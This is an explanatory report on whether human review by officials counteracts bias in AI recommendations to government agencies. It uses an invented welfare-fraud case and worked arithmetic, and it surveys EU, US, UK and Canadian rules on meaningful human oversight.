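# Using human review to counteract bias in AI recommendations to government

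## How AI recommendations enter government decisions, and where bias comes in

Government agencies make a very large number of decisions about individuals, such as who receives a benefit, which family a social worker visits, and which defendant waits for trial at home. Many agencies now process these cases with an AI system before an official looks at them. The system produces an AI recommendation, which can be a score, a ranking, a flag, a summary or a proposed action, and the official may accept or reject it. The official who sees the recommendation and makes or confirms the decision is the reviewer, and a decision that departs from the recommendation is an override.

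Government use of AI recommendations is spreading fastest where agencies handle many small payments. US states face federal penalties for errors in food benefits, and according to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026), they are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems that scan applications. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is trying out a model that picks benefit claims for review, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) quotes the department's promise that a member of staff will always make the decision. Human review is the usual answer to the fear that such systems are biased, meaning they err systematically in one direction. Whether it works depends on where the bias comes from and whether the reviewer can see it.

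### One claim, from data to appeal

Westmark, an invented city, pays income support to 10,000 claimants, 8,000 of them citizens and 2,000 foreign nationals. It cannot check every claim, so it buys a fraud-referral tool. The tool gives each claim a score between 0 and 1 and sends those above a cut-off to a reviewer, Mark, who reads the file and either closes it or opens an investigation. One claimant, Ana, is a foreign national who cleans for three employers. Her pay changes every month, and she has reported all of it correctly.

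Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model that computed a risk score from 15 features of a welfare application. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home.

Bias can enter Westmark's tool through the record of past enforcement, before anyone writes any code. Suppose that 5% of claims in both groups contain a serious error, and that in earlier years officials checked one in ten of the 8,000 citizens' claims and three in ten of the 2,000 foreign nationals' claims. They will have found about 40 errors among citizens (5% of 800) and 30 among foreign nationals (5% of 600). In these records, 0.5% of all citizens' claims and 1.5% of all foreign nationals' claims ended in a confirmed error, so a model trained to predict confirmed errors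 scores foreign nationals as three times as risky. This disparity arises without anyone falsifying records, entirely because officials checked foreign nationals' claims at three times the rate.

Training the model only on the claims that officials checked would remove this distortion only if they had picked those claims at random within each group. An office that follows tip-offs and hunches does not pick claims that way. The office knows the truth only about the cases somebody examined, a problem statisticians call selective labels. O'Sullivan (2026) argues in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* that welfare-fraud models routinely have this problem, because the state has long watched poor and minority households more closely than others.

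The findings in the old files may reflect prejudice. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes how a British medical school in the 1980s built a program to sort applications, using the school's past admissions as examples. The earlier selectors had favoured men and people without an immigrant background, and the program did the same.

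Someone then has to decide what the tool should predict. Westmark wants to predict deliberate fraud but has few proven cases, so it settles for "any overpayment above €200". That target includes honest mistakes, which are more common among people whose pay varies, so Ana's score goes up even if the historical record is perfect. In Zuiderveen Borgesius's example from hiring, an employer who defines a good worker as one who is rarely late will mark down people who live far from the city centre, who may be disproportionately immigrants. Amsterdam's model predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted to Lighthouse Reports that this label left room for subjective interpretation.

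Westmark should probably delete nationality from the data, but other features, such as postcode or the number of employers a person has, may correlate with nationality closely enough to act as a proxy. In Britain, Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the Department for Work and Pensions' own assessment of a benefit-fraud model had found statistically significant disparities by nationality, as well as by age, disability and marital status. The IMA (2026), a watchdog for citizens' rights, later inspected the department's information about its model for benefit advances and was assured that nationality was not among the risk factors. Both statements can be true, because a model can produce disparities by nationality without using nationality as a risk factor.

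The cut-off is also a choice, though people easily mistake it for a technical setting. A lower cut-off catches more errors but produces more wrongful flags, which are recommendations to act against someone the agency should have left alone. Where foreign nationals already score higher, the cut-off also determines how much of that difference turns into investigations. The meaning of a score also depends on the mix of cases in the training data. In Amsterdam, more than half of the training examples were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas the city's old manual process had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. A score learned from those examples may not mean the same thing when applied to beneficiaries in general.

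People may disagree about whether a tool is biased even when they have the same figures. Lighthouse Reports calculated that Amsterdam's original model flagged 43.9% of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing to warrant it, compared with 25.9% of the Dutch ones. By that measure, it disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants. But among the people it flagged, the flag was wrong for 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch, so by that measure it disadvantaged Dutch applicants. If the true rate of problems differs between groups, narrowing the gap on one measure widens it on another, however carefully the tool is designed. The city chose to equalise the share of each group's members who are wrongly flagged, reasoning that a needless investigation does harm and no group should bear more of that harm than another.

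Ana's file now reaches Mark, who believed long before the tool arrived that foreign nationals hide cash work. He opens an investigation, the investigator misreads a late payment from one employer as undeclared income, and Westmark stops Ana's benefit. In a real case, Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* found that Rotterdam had investigated thousands of welfare recipients with high scores since 2018, and that hundreds had lost their benefits.

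Ana can appeal, but only after the harm is done, and she has to start the appeal herself. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, points out that many people lack the knowledge and means to ask for a review, and that a remedy can be slow even for those who have them. So the appeals that reach Westmark over-represent its mistakes about claimants who have time, advice and a good command of the language.

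Even a careful official who checks a list of recommended people will not find those who are missing from it. This matters most when the tool recommends whom to help. During the pandemic, Togo used satellite images and mobile-phone records to direct emergency cash to poor people. Devpolicy Blog's *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?* (2026) reports that in the rural programme the method identified 47% of poor individuals, compared with 33% for targeting by area. However accurate the model was, the method also left the 15% of individuals who lived in households without a phone at risk of exclusion.

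### How the official and the tool combine

Mark's prejudice and the tool's skew do not simply add up. What comes out depends on how he treats the recommendation.

Mark may rely too much on the tool's recommendation. Automation bias is relying on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants, and it takes two forms. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows wrong advice. For example, Ana's payslips are in the file and match her declaration, but because the tool has flagged her, Mark assumes it has detected something he cannot see. In an error of omission, he misses a problem the tool did not flag, such as a forged tenancy agreement in a claim with a low score. Researchers first studied automation bias in aviation and healthcare, according to *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring decisions. In the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), Bengio, Clare and colleagues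 conclude that it persists with AI tools and that evidence of it in work with generative AI has accumulated. They also conclude that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so a single estimate of its effect would not fit every human review.

Mark may also rely on the tool too little. Algorithm aversion is rejecting an algorithm's advice even when following it would lead to better decisions. After one embarrassing wrongful flag, Mark closes every referral from the tool within a minute, including the sound ones. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, lists both rejection on principle and blind acceptance as reasons human intervention can make a system's results worse. In some offices, aversion may be more common than over-reliance. When Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed frontline officials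 about their algorithmic tools, most described combining the tool with their own judgement, a smaller number ignored it, and deference was rare. The interviews rely on self-reports, though, and officials who defer out of habit may not notice that they do.

Selective adherence means following a recommendation only when it fits one's prior view of a person or group, and it is harder to spot than either of the other two. For example, Mark receives two flags on the same morning with equal scores, both for irregular pay. He investigates Ana but closes the file of another citizen whose explanation he finds plausible.

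Human review can introduce bias even while it removes errors. Suppose Westmark has repaired its tool, so that it now wrongly flags exactly 1% of each group, or 80 citizens and 20 foreign nationals. Mark correctly clears 60 of the citizens and 5 of the foreign nationals, which reduces the number of wrongful flags from 100 to 35. The remaining flags fall on 20 citizens (0.25% of the group) and 15 foreign nationals (0.75%). The tool treated the two groups equally, but after Mark's review the process wrongly pursues foreign nationals at three times the rate of citizens.

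### Bias against groups and bias in judgement

The word "bias" has had two meanings here. Bias against a group is systematic error that affects some people more than others. Bias in judgement is a systematic tendency to favour one kind of conclusion, and it may not involve a social group.

An intelligence analyst may already believe that a warehouse stores weapons when an AI system summarises two hundred reports and ranks it as a probable depot. If she then reads closely the reports that support the ranking and skims the delivery records that suggest the warehouse stores furniture, she is showing confirmation bias. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes the same bias in doctors who give too much weight to evidence for the diagnosis they already presume and ignore the evidence against it. The analyst's error is a bias because it favours what she already believed, even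 though it does not discriminate by nationality or sex. The AI system's ranking reinforces that belief.

Bias against a group and bias in judgement need different checks. Bias against a group is usually invisible in a single file. Mark can give a decent reason for investigating Ana and a decent reason for letting the citizen go, and the pattern shows only when the agency compares hundreds of decisions. This statistical check requires the agency to know which group each person belongs to. Bias in judgement can be present in a single decision, so the agency needs to look at the reasoning behind it. It can have a second person judge the evidence without seeing the recommendation, or add a seeded case, a test file with a known correct answer, to see whether the reviewer catches a wrong recommendation.

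Passing one check is little evidence of passing the other. If Mark approved every flag without reading it, his override rate would be zero for both citizens and foreign nationals, and he would add no disparity beyond what the tool already contained, but he would be useless as a safeguard because he would correct none of the tool's errors.

### Where the person stands

"Human oversight" covers several arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, as Mark does. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. If Westmark let its tool suspend payments automatically while a supervisor followed the day's suspensions on a screen and could halt them, the supervisor would be on the loop. The supervisor must be able to use that power in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on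 human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for the EU's own institutions, includes a question on whether operators can stop the entire system when they suspect a systemic fault, without risk of reprisal. Review on appeal comes later, when someone affected by a decision asks for a person to look at it again.

All of these work on the tool's output. Mark can help Ana, but he cannot change the prediction target that brought her case to him, the old enforcement records, or the cut-off. A supervisor can stop the tool and an appeal officer can reverse its result, but neither can redesign it in that role. Those changes require institutional oversight of the whole system by a council, a regulator, an audit office, or the agency's own leadership answering to one of them. Green argues that institutional oversight should come first. Under his proposal, an agency would have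 to justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in the decision at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the case before the agency could use the tool. The EDPS checklist similarly says that a system needing frequent human intervention to avoid harm has a design fault, which should be fixed before the system is put into service.

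Institutional oversight also misses some problems. A council that approves a sound design in January will not notice that Mark treats two identical flags differently in June. The legal requirements for each arrangement are a separate matter from the problems people can detect through it.

### Who corrects whom

Agencies pair officials with AI systems in two conflicting hopes, and often hold both without noticing the conflict. They hope the official will use knowledge the tool lacks to catch its mistakes. They also hope the tool will correct the official, on the argument that it is free of prejudice against groups such as foreign nationals and will hold the official to a consistent standard. Amsterdam had this second hope for its model, which it wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform human caseworkers. O'Sullivan notes that the Dutch government presented its scoring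 system for childcare benefits as a way to replace discretionary human judgement with objective data. In the scandal that followed, tens of thousands of families were wrongly accused of fraud. Rules that put an official in charge of the final decision reflect the first hope, so an agency can buy a tool because it distrusts its officials' judgement and then rely on the same officials to catch the tool's mistakes.

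The hopes require opposite behavior from Mark, because he must override the tool to correct its mistakes and defer to it to have his own corrected. An override rate alone therefore can't show whether his review helps. Suppose the tool sends him 100 flags, of which 60 are sound and 40 wrongful, and he overrides 20, a rate of 20%. If all 20 were wrongful, he has halved the tool's mistakes. If he chose at random, he has on average thrown out 12 sound referrals and spared 8 innocent people.

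The agency can hold both hopes at once, but only if it has thought through how to divide the work between the tool and the reviewer. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns against assuming that people and machines will automatically complement each other, since a bad arrangement can combine the weaknesses of both. Westmark might let the tool decide which files get opened, because Mark's hunches about foreign nationals are worse than its scores. Mark could then establish the facts inside each file, because the tool cannot detect that one of Ana's employers pays a month late. Westmark would then have to check whether he is in fact better than the tool at that task.

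## What civilian law requires of the human reviewer

Almost no law would require Westmark to check whether Mark is better than the tool. Most rules only require an agency to show that a person took part in the decision. Stricter ones require it to show that the person had the competence and authority to decide otherwise. An agency needs to know which of these it must prove and what records it must be able to show a claimant, court or auditor.

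### When a score counts as the decision

In the European Union, the general rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Stopping Ana's benefit has a legal effect, but Article 22 does not cover the decision if Mark made it, because it was then not based solely on automated processing.

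An agency therefore has an incentive to have an official simply click "approve" at the end of the process. Data protection authorities recognized this early. Green quotes guidance from their joint EU body, which required oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". He also quotes Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which wrote that rubber-stamping a decision does not take it outside Article 22. Both bodies warned that if reviewers agree with a system too often, its decisions may count as solely automated. This advice is a problem for an agency with a good tool, because a reviewer can satisfy it by overriding the tool at random.

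The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned a person who was refused a bank loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had merely supplied a number, but the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. Without the Court's reading, the law would have had a gap, since the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, claimed to have decided nothing. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) counts the ruling among the landmark cases in which the Court has tied human intervention to the fairness of automated decisions.

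SCHUFA concerned one company scoring people for another, so lawyers can argue about how far the ruling applies to an agency that runs its own tool for its own staff. They can also argue about whether opening an investigation, as opposed to stopping a payment, affects Ana significantly enough. It is safer for Westmark to assume that Mark's signature proves little. Westmark should be able to produce files in which he closed a case despite a high score, with his reasons, and to show what information he had besides the score.

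### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the reviewer's role in much more detail. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include tools that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits or to revoke or reclaim them, and many tools for policing, migration and the courts. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It divides the duties for high-risk systems between the provider, usually the company that builds the system, and the deployer, here the agency that uses it.

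Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly concerns the provider, who must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any case, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. This duty is rather weak, because an official can be aware of automation bias and still follow bad advice.

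The rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a watchlist, is much more concrete. An agency may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. An officer who knows that a colleague has already confirmed the match may rely on the colleague's judgment instead of examining the face. But where lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate, EU or national law can lift it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, the fields in which governments have most use for such systems.

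Article 26 would require Westmark, as the agency using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Westmark would also have to monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people like Ana that it uses such a system in decisions about them. Under Article 27, a public body must also assess how the system could affect fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment covers the groups the system is likely to affect, the harm it could do them, the arrangements for human oversight, and what the agency will do if the harm occurs.

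Westmark would need a record of Mark's training, written authority for him to close referrals, and an assessment that covers foreign nationals if the tool is likely to affect them. It would not need to show that he catches any errors. Article 27 requires the agency to describe its oversight, and that description can be accurate even if the oversight is useless.

The Act may require Mark to look for bias against groups, though Corrêa and colleagues note that its binding part does not define fairness. The stated purpose of oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Because non-discrimination is a fundamental right in the EU, they infer that lawmakers meant human overseers to counter biased output too, but they admit that this may be a high expectation.

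None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the package took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems they already used into compliance. Article 22 will therefore remain the main EU-wide rule on how substantial Mark's involvement must be for some time.

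### The American test of a "principal basis"

US federal agencies follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), usually called M-25-21. This memorandum comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the agencies for the White House. It does not cover the state offices that run food benefits. It also excludes national security systems, which have their own memoranda.

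The memorandum's demanding rules apply only to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including detecting benefit fraud, predicting reoffending, assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals who want to enter the country, and hiring federal staff. An official who thinks one of these uses is not high-impact must tell the agency's chief AI officer in writing.

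For a high-impact use, the agency must be able to document seven minimum practices:

- testing before deployment that reflects the outcomes expected in the real world;
- an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review and the official accepting the risk must sign;
- continuing monitoring for adverse impacts, including possible violations of civil rights law;
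- periodic training and assessment of the staff who act on the output;
- human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe where practicable;
- timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- a way for users and the public to give feedback.

The memorandum contains no standard for what makes oversight "suitable", so each agency decides that for itself. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to bring a system into compliance or stop using it. A chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular system if following it would raise the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must recertify the waiver every year, report it to OMB and publish a summary. Small, short pilot projects are exempt if the chief AI officer has certified them.

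M-25-21 replaced a Biden administration memorandum and kept most of its procedures, but the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that the emphasis on algorithmic bias was gone. Agencies must still describe in the impact assessment how they will deal with expected harms such as unlawful discrimination. An agency that wants to compare errors between groups can still cite M-25-21 as its basis, but it has to justify the work as protecting civil rights rather than as addressing bias.

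Federal policy does use the word "unbiased", but in a different sense. Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles" for large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The principles are truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma that models must not favour. OMB then wrote the principles into its purchasing rules. *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026) reports that agencies must now collect documents such as acceptable use policies and data cards from vendors to assess whether their models comply. A model could pass this assessment even if it wrongly flagged foreign nationals at three times the rate of citizens.

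### How human review can switch the safeguards off

Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. But the phrase "principal basis" leaves room to argue that a reviewer changes the classification, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, made that argument in August 2026. OPM reasoned that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the AI-assisted work, as quoted in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM added that oversight alone does not create an exemption, but that the official's independent review gives the decision its own justification. It concluded that AI used to evaluate job applicants is in most cases not high-impact, so agencies need not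 follow the minimum practices.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that the guidance was generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions. But he pointed out that summaries of candidates and recommendations about them will strongly influence who gets the job.

OPM's reasoning has a further problem. Whether a reviewer evaluates a recommendation independently or leans on it is a question of fact, which an agency would answer by testing and monitoring. OPM's reading lets the agency assume that its reviewers are independent and skip the tests that could prove it wrong. The AI Act as adopted has a similar-looking exemption for listed systems that do not materially influence a decision, but it never covers a system that profiles individuals, so Westmark's tool would stay high-risk in the EU however carefully Mark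 worked.

Other agencies had read the test this way before OPM did. The 2025 federal inventory listed about 3,600 AI uses, 12% of which agencies classed as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Agencies decided that another 110 uses were not high-impact, although OMB presumes that they are. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution found that many agencies justified this with the "principal basis" test, which she considers extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's policy, suggested asking instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That question would be much easier to answer, and it would cover almost every system with a human reviewer.

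### What agencies had done by April 2026

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had met the deadline. The Department of Labor said it had put every required practice in place for the single high-impact use in its inventory. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the monitoring protocols were unfinished and nobody had completed an independent review.

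Other agencies reclassified high-impact uses as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for both of its deployed high-impact uses, two versions of Microsoft's Copilot, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had posted no update and did not answer the reporters. Some of these reclassifications may well be right, since an office assistant like Copilot doesn't obviously threaten anyone's rights. But unless an agency gives its reasons, the public can't tell whether it reclassified a system on the merits or for convenience.

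The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published its updated AI inventory in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department's border agency downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased the risk management entries it had already made. Its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, moved a licence-plate reader that had been operational since September 2025 back to pilot status, where the minimum practices largely do not apply. DHS also upgraded one screening tool to high-impact but recorded that an appeal process was not applicable to it. In a clearer change, possibly for the better, ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond.

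Agencies rarely used waivers. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a document search tool that the Department of Energy did not class as high-impact. Reclassifying a tool may be easier than getting a waiver, since it requires no yearly certification.

Checking a federal agency's reviewers later also requires the recommendations they saw, which the agency may not have kept. Under the US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, AI output can become a federal record when an agency relies on it in making a decision. However, some of these records count as "intermediary", and the agency may destroy those once it has created the next record in the chain. If an agency deletes the AI's recommendations after reviewers sign off, it can no longer work out how often reviewers departed from them, or in whose cases.

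### Britain and Canada

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 and put the regulators' term "meaningful" into the statute. A decision is now solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone who judges this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. The Act also made solely automated decisions easier to justify, so less now depends on whether human involvement is meaningful. Outside sensitive categories of data such as health and ethnicity, an agency may generally automate a significant decision if it informs the person, hears their side, and lets them contest the result and obtain human intervention.

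Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that assist an official as well as systems that replace one, so a department that adds a human reviewer must still comply. The duties increase with the impact of the decision. In the 2021 text, which Green quotes, decisions with a high or very high impact need "specific human intervention points", and a person must make the final decision. The Canadian government has since revised the directive, and departments should work from the current wording. Its basic design avoids the difficulty with "principal basis" because the duties depend on how much the decision matters to the person affected, rather than on how much the official relied on the machine.

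### Green's case against relying on reviewers

All of these rules rest on the assumption that a reviewer with the right powers will use them well. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed the official's discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" oversight. None of the seven precisely defined "meaningful", but Green drew three common elements from them. The reviewer must understand how the algorithm works, be able to disagree with it, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm.

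Green then compared these elements with research on how people behave. Judges already have full authority to override risk scores, and they often use it to detain people whose scores favored release. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Automation bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were, though they were free to reject them. Green also thinks it is harder to judge the quality of an algorithm's prediction than to make one's own, which is the task that review replaced.

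Some of this evidence comes from experiments with laypeople, and the findings are not all consistent. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff were able to override many of its errors. He also calls the extent to which better design could improve oversight an open empirical question. His article gives good evidence that reviewers often fail at this, but not that they can't do it.

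Green's other objection, which would hold even if reviewers improved, is that requiring human oversight makes a faulty system look acceptable and shifts the blame to the person with the least control over it. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts rearrest, at sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence under appeal because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because there is no point in using a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, a better safeguard is needed than the court's reassurance.

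The shift in blame is clearest in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers. So did the police chief, who called it sloppy investigative work despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. If Westmark's tool ruins Ana's year, Mark will be the one who signed, although he chose neither the prediction target nor the cut-off.

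### Putting the burden of proof on the agency

Under Green's institutional oversight, the starting assumption is that human review does not work, and the agency has to prove otherwise. The agency would first check whether society should ban the use outright, as Green thinks it should ban police facial recognition. It would then judge how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, the agency can rely mostly on the algorithm, and too much human involvement may make the results worse. People should decide alone when the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion. They should also decide alone in the mixed cases, unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

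Developers would do that research first with laypeople using the algorithm in a laboratory, because such studies are quick and harm nobody, and then with practitioners. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring afterwards, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. Public approval would come last. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent before they use surveillance technology. For federal agencies, he suggests the notice-and-comment procedure they already follow when they make regulations.

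A city of Westmark's size could hardly run the two rounds of experiments that the proposal requires for every tool it buys. The proposal also treats human judgement as the safe default, but in Westmark that means relying on Mark, who is prejudiced. Green says that agencies have other ways to constrain officials' discretion, but rejecting a biased tool does not by itself address bias among staff.

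Corrêa and colleagues take a more hopeful view of the AI Act. They accept that overseers may rely too much on a system or lack the time and knowledge to challenge it, but they argue that the Act addresses some of this, for instance through its AI literacy provisions. They think human oversight still seems preferable, from a regulator's point of view, to going without the extra safeguard. They also give two reasons for oversight that do not depend on catching errors. A person has to answer for the decision because nobody can hold an AI system liable, and a person can respond to circumstances that a fixed standard ignores, such as when a teacher learns that a failing pupil is caring for siblings. The Detroit case weakens the liability argument, because the person who answered for the arrest was not the person who chose the system.

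They qualify their defence by identifying four problems to fix. They conclude that the Act only partly supports fairness because of how it splits oversight duties between provider and deployer, its lack of provisions on oversight by the organisation as a whole, its failure to specify how long oversight should last, and the risk that explanations will increase over-reliance. Several of these problems are close to Green's complaints.

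The Act has also changed since Green assessed the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which did not contain the fundamental rights assessment now in Article 27. The agency must write this assessment before launch and notify an authority, and could use it to meet much of the burden of proof he wants. For example, Westmark could test Mark on twenty seeded cases before the tool goes live and report in the assessment how many of the wrong recommendations he caught.

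## Testing whether human review reduces bias before deployment

Twenty seeded cases would show whether Mark notices wrong recommendations at all. They would show little about whether his review makes Westmark's decisions fairer, which depends on what would happen without him and whether he catches mistakes about foreign nationals as often as mistakes about citizens. To find out, Westmark has to compare three ways of deciding the same kind of claim, counting errors separately by group for each: officials alone, the AI alone, and officials who see the AI recommendation. An agency that did this before launch would have much of the proof Green wants.

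### Officials alone, AI alone, and both together

Suppose Westmark takes claims whose correct outcome it already knows and looks first at the claimants it should not pursue. These invented figures show how often it would wrongly pursue them under each arrangement.

| Who decides | Citizens | Foreign nationals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials alone | 8% | 24% | 3 |
| AI alone | 10% | 20% | 2 |
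| Officials with AI | 4% | 12% | 3 |

Westmark's director compares the bottom row with the top one and announces that the tool has halved wrongful investigations in both groups. A claimants' union compares the bottom row with the middle one and objects that the officials have made a biased tool more biased. Both are right, because the first comparison measures the effect of giving officials the tool, and the second measures the effect of having officials review its recommendations. Westmark would have missed at least one of these findings if it had tested only two of the three arrangements.

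The AI-alone figures are easy to get, since Westmark can run the tool on the test claims and treat every flag as a decision. For the other two sets of figures, Westmark should choose at random which claims reach an official with a recommendation attached. If officials could choose when to consult the tool, they might consult it mainly on difficult claims, and the tool could then be blamed for errors caused by the difficulty of those claims. No official should judge the same claim twice, because he may remember what the tool recommended.

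### The arithmetic of catching errors

A short formula connects the AI's errors to the final ones. Among people in one group whom the agency should leave alone:

final wrongful rate = f(1 − c) + (1 − f)m

Here f is the AI's wrongful-flag rate, c is the share of those flags that reviewers reject, and m is the rate at which reviewers wrongly act on people the AI did not flag. The first term counts wrongful flags that survive review, and the second counts mistakes reviewers add. In Westmark, m is 0 because Mark never sees an unflagged claim, but m can be high for a judge who sees every defendant.

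Suppose a tool wrongly flags 10% of citizens and 20% of foreign nationals. If Mark rejects half of the wrongful flags in each group, the rates fall to 5% and 10%, but foreign nationals still face twice the risk. If he instead rejects 60% of the wrongful flags on citizens and 40% of those on foreign nationals, the rates fall to 4% and 12%, as in the bottom row of the table. Both rates are lower than before his review, but the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 3.

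The tool's ratio therefore stays exactly the same if Mark catches the same share of its mistakes in both groups. To remove the disparity, he has to catch a larger share of the mistakes about the group that the tool treats worse. If he rejects 50% of the wrongful flags on citizens, he must reject 75% of those on foreign nationals to bring both groups' wrongful flag rates to 5%. In general, when m is 0, the catch rate needed for the second group is 1 − (f₁/f₂)(1 − c₁). This would be hard for any reviewer, and Mark's prejudice makes him more likely to miss mistakes about foreign nationals.

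Westmark could also measure the disparity as the gap between the two groups' rates of wrongful flags, which starts at 10 percentage points and shrinks to 5 if Mark is even-handed and to 8 if he is prejudiced. By that measure, even the prejudiced review helps. If Westmark instead counts the people wrongly investigated, the prejudiced review does better than the even-handed one. Suppose 5% of claims contain a serious error. That leaves 7,600 citizens and 1,900 foreign nationals who should not be investigated, and the tool wrongly flags 1,140 of them. The even-handed Mark reduces that to 570 (380 citizens and 190 foreign nationals). The prejudiced Mark reduces it to 532 (304 and 228), because most claimants are citizens and he is good at clearing citizens. An agency that tested only overall accuracy would therefore prefer him. Westmark should choose its measure before it sees the results, so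 that nobody can pick the one that makes the system look best.

A small m can undo much of the benefit of good review. Suppose Mark reaches the 50% and 75% that equality requires, but Westmark also lets officials open files on tip-offs. If those officials wrongly pursue 1% of unflagged citizens and 4% of unflagged foreign nationals, the final rates are 5.9% and 8.2%, though a test that covered only flagged claims would show equal rates.

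The formula also covers only people whom the agency should leave alone, so a reviewer who rejected every flag would get a perfect result. Westmark also has to count the correct flags that Mark rejects, again by group. If the tool flags 80% of the claims that contain real errors and Mark rejects a tenth of those flags, Westmark catches 72% of the claims with errors and misses 28%.

### What experiments found about accuracy

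Researchers have often compared the performance of people, AI and the two together, though mostly on accuracy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, as a government reviewer's work usually does. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

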